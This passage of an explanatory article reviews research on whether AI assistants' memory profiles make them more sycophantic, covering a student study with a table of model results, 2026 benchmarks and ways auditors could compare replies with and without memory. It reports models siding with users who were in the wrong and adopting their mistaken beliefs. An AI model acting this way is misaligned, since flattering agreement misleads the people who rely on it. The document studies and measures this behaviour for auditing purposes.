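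OpenAI wrote that memory worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but "we don't have evidence that it broadly increases it." It published no figures for either claim. The lack of evidence for a broad effect is not very reassuring, because the company had just admitted that its release tests did not measure sycophancy. It may have compared accounts with and without memory after the withdrawal, but it didn't report doing so. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process but didn't specify whether they would include users' memories.

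### Replies with and without memory

Reading affected users' profiles would not have answered the question either. A profile might record that a user is a student, likes short answers and has been arguing with a flatmate. Such a profile contains no instruction to take the user's side, so only comparing replies with and without it can show whether it has that effect.

Jain and Park made this comparison with 38 students at US colleges. For two weeks, the students used the researchers' own chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.1 Mini, for questions they would normally put to an assistant. Each student asked 90 questions on average, in a conversation that averaged about 34,000 tokens. The researchers then used a language model to condense each conversation into a memory profile.

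The researchers took ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only cases in which the forum had decided that the poster did. They rewrote each one so that any student could plausibly have asked it, ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" Five models answered without any context, with a student's conversations, or with a student's profile. GPT-4o judged the answers and counted one as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. On a sample of 300 answers, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

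| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with the student's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

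The changes are regression estimates in percentage points, so a profile would raise Gemini's rate from 30% to about 75%. Strictly, these estimates apply to students who were neither men nor liberals, because the researchers allowed the effect to differ between groups. However, they found no significant differences.

The results show that reading the conversations reveals little about how they will affect a model. All five models received the same students' conversations, which raised sycophancy by 2 points for Claude and 25 for Llama. Unrelated, computer-generated conversations with no information about the student also raised it, by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama.

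The profiles may not have caused the whole increase in the last column. Along with the profiles, the researchers gave the model an instruction to personalise the answer, which they suggest may have mattered more than the information about the user. Commercial assistants also surround memories with instructions that users don't normally see, so a user could read a whole profile and still miss the instruction that made the model agreeable. Separating the two effects would require another comparison, with the same instruction and an empty or unrelated profile.

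The study also tested whether models adopted users' political views. Students compared explanations of ten political topics that the models wrote with and without access to their conversations, and rated how closely each matched their own opinions. Access to the conversations made no significant difference on its own. But when the model could guess a student's views accurately, its explanations moved closer to those views, by up to half a point on a four-point scale. This part covered only Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini, and did not test memory profiles.

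The researchers ran a simple method themselves to produce the students' profiles, because developers can't use commercial assistants' memory features through the companies' programming interfaces. The study therefore can't show how much ChatGPT's or Gemini's real memory increases agreement. Two weeks of one long conversation is also different from years of separate chats. GPT-5.1's result is a reason not to assume that every model has the problem, although a different form of memory might still affect GPT-5.1.

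### Follow-up studies in 2026

Later studies used simulated users, which let researchers control what the memory contained. *Recalling Too Well* used 598 questions about science, medicine and moral dilemmas. For each question, a simulated user expressed a related mistaken belief in an earlier chat. The model then answered the question with either the whole chat or only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it. The researchers counted how often the model was right without any context but switched to the answer the user's mistake supported when given the chat or the notes.

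For GPT-5.2, this happened in 5.7% of the moral dilemmas when the model had the whole chat and in 41.2% when it had notes from a system called Mem0. The effect was much smaller for science and medicine, where the rate rose from 1.1% to 3.5%. Mem0's notes for the moral dilemmas averaged only 47 tokens, or about 35 words. Anyone could read them in a few seconds, but Mem0 had kept the user's belief and dropped the assistant's objections.

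Sycophancy with Mem0 barely changed when the simulated assistant challenged the user's mistake instead of supporting it (42.1% compared with 43.7%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user then accepted the correction. According to Rehberger's printouts, ChatGPT's 2025 block of recent conversations also contained users' messages without the replies, so it might have had a similar weakness, though nobody has tested this on the real product. When the simulated user had been right about a moral dilemma, the stored belief helped, correcting between 72% and 87% of the models' wrong answers.

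*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) placed a misleading memory before factual questions, such as the user's memory of learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most affected of three models, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the share of answers that matched the user's mistake rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. Because the model often gave the mistaken answer without any memory, an overseer who looked only at replies with memory would have blamed memory for all 52.3%, when it accounted for about 28 points.

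In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the largest figure, a median failure rate of 97% among 18 models tested on 200 sets of memories and questions designed to expose sycophancy. In another 200 cases, which tested whether irrelevant memories distorted the models' answers, the median failure rate was 53%. The researchers used a search procedure that favoured examples on which models failed, so these rates do not estimate how often assistants fail in ordinary use, but they do show that such failures are easy to produce in many models.

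*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports a smaller effect in another artificial test. Placing a matching profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Conversations that revealed a personality, without a profile, raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the conversations were from a different simulated person. The effect was largest when the profile was near the question, but users who read their memories in the settings can't see where the product will place them.

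Asking users may not reveal whether memory has changed the replies. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people used a chatbot over several sessions, with or without memory. The two groups did not differ significantly in how appropriate they found its responses, how competent they rated it, or how much they regretted sharing information. Perhaps memory made little difference in that trial, or perhaps people didn't notice the difference, since someone who sees only the personalised answer has nothing to compare it with.

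### Who could run the comparison

Users can try the comparison with temporary chats, but they can easily detect only large effects this way. Suppose an assistant sides with the user in 30% of replies without memory and 75% with it, as Gemini did in Jain and Park's study. About 16 replies under each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If memory raised the rate only to 37%, an increase close to the 7 points reported in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the test would need about 710 replies under each condition. Few users would collect that many by hand, but a company could easily automate the test.

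A company could also remove one sentence from a profile at a time, keeping the model, instructions and question the same. *ConMem* uses a model to check whether a memory affected a reply and to class each change as useful, unnecessary or risky. A change might be risky because it relied on a false or private detail, for example. This model can make mistakes, so people would need to review a sample of its decisions.

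An outside auditor may be able to test how memory changes an assistant's replies without reading anyone's memories. With users' consent, OpenAI or Google could run an agreed set of questions on those users' accounts, with memory on and off, and give the auditor the scores. A parents' group could then learn whether memory made ChatGPT more likely to endorse dangerous dieting to teenagers. The auditor would still need to verify that the company had used the real profiles and the same model for both sets of replies, which a regulator with powers under Article 58 could check.
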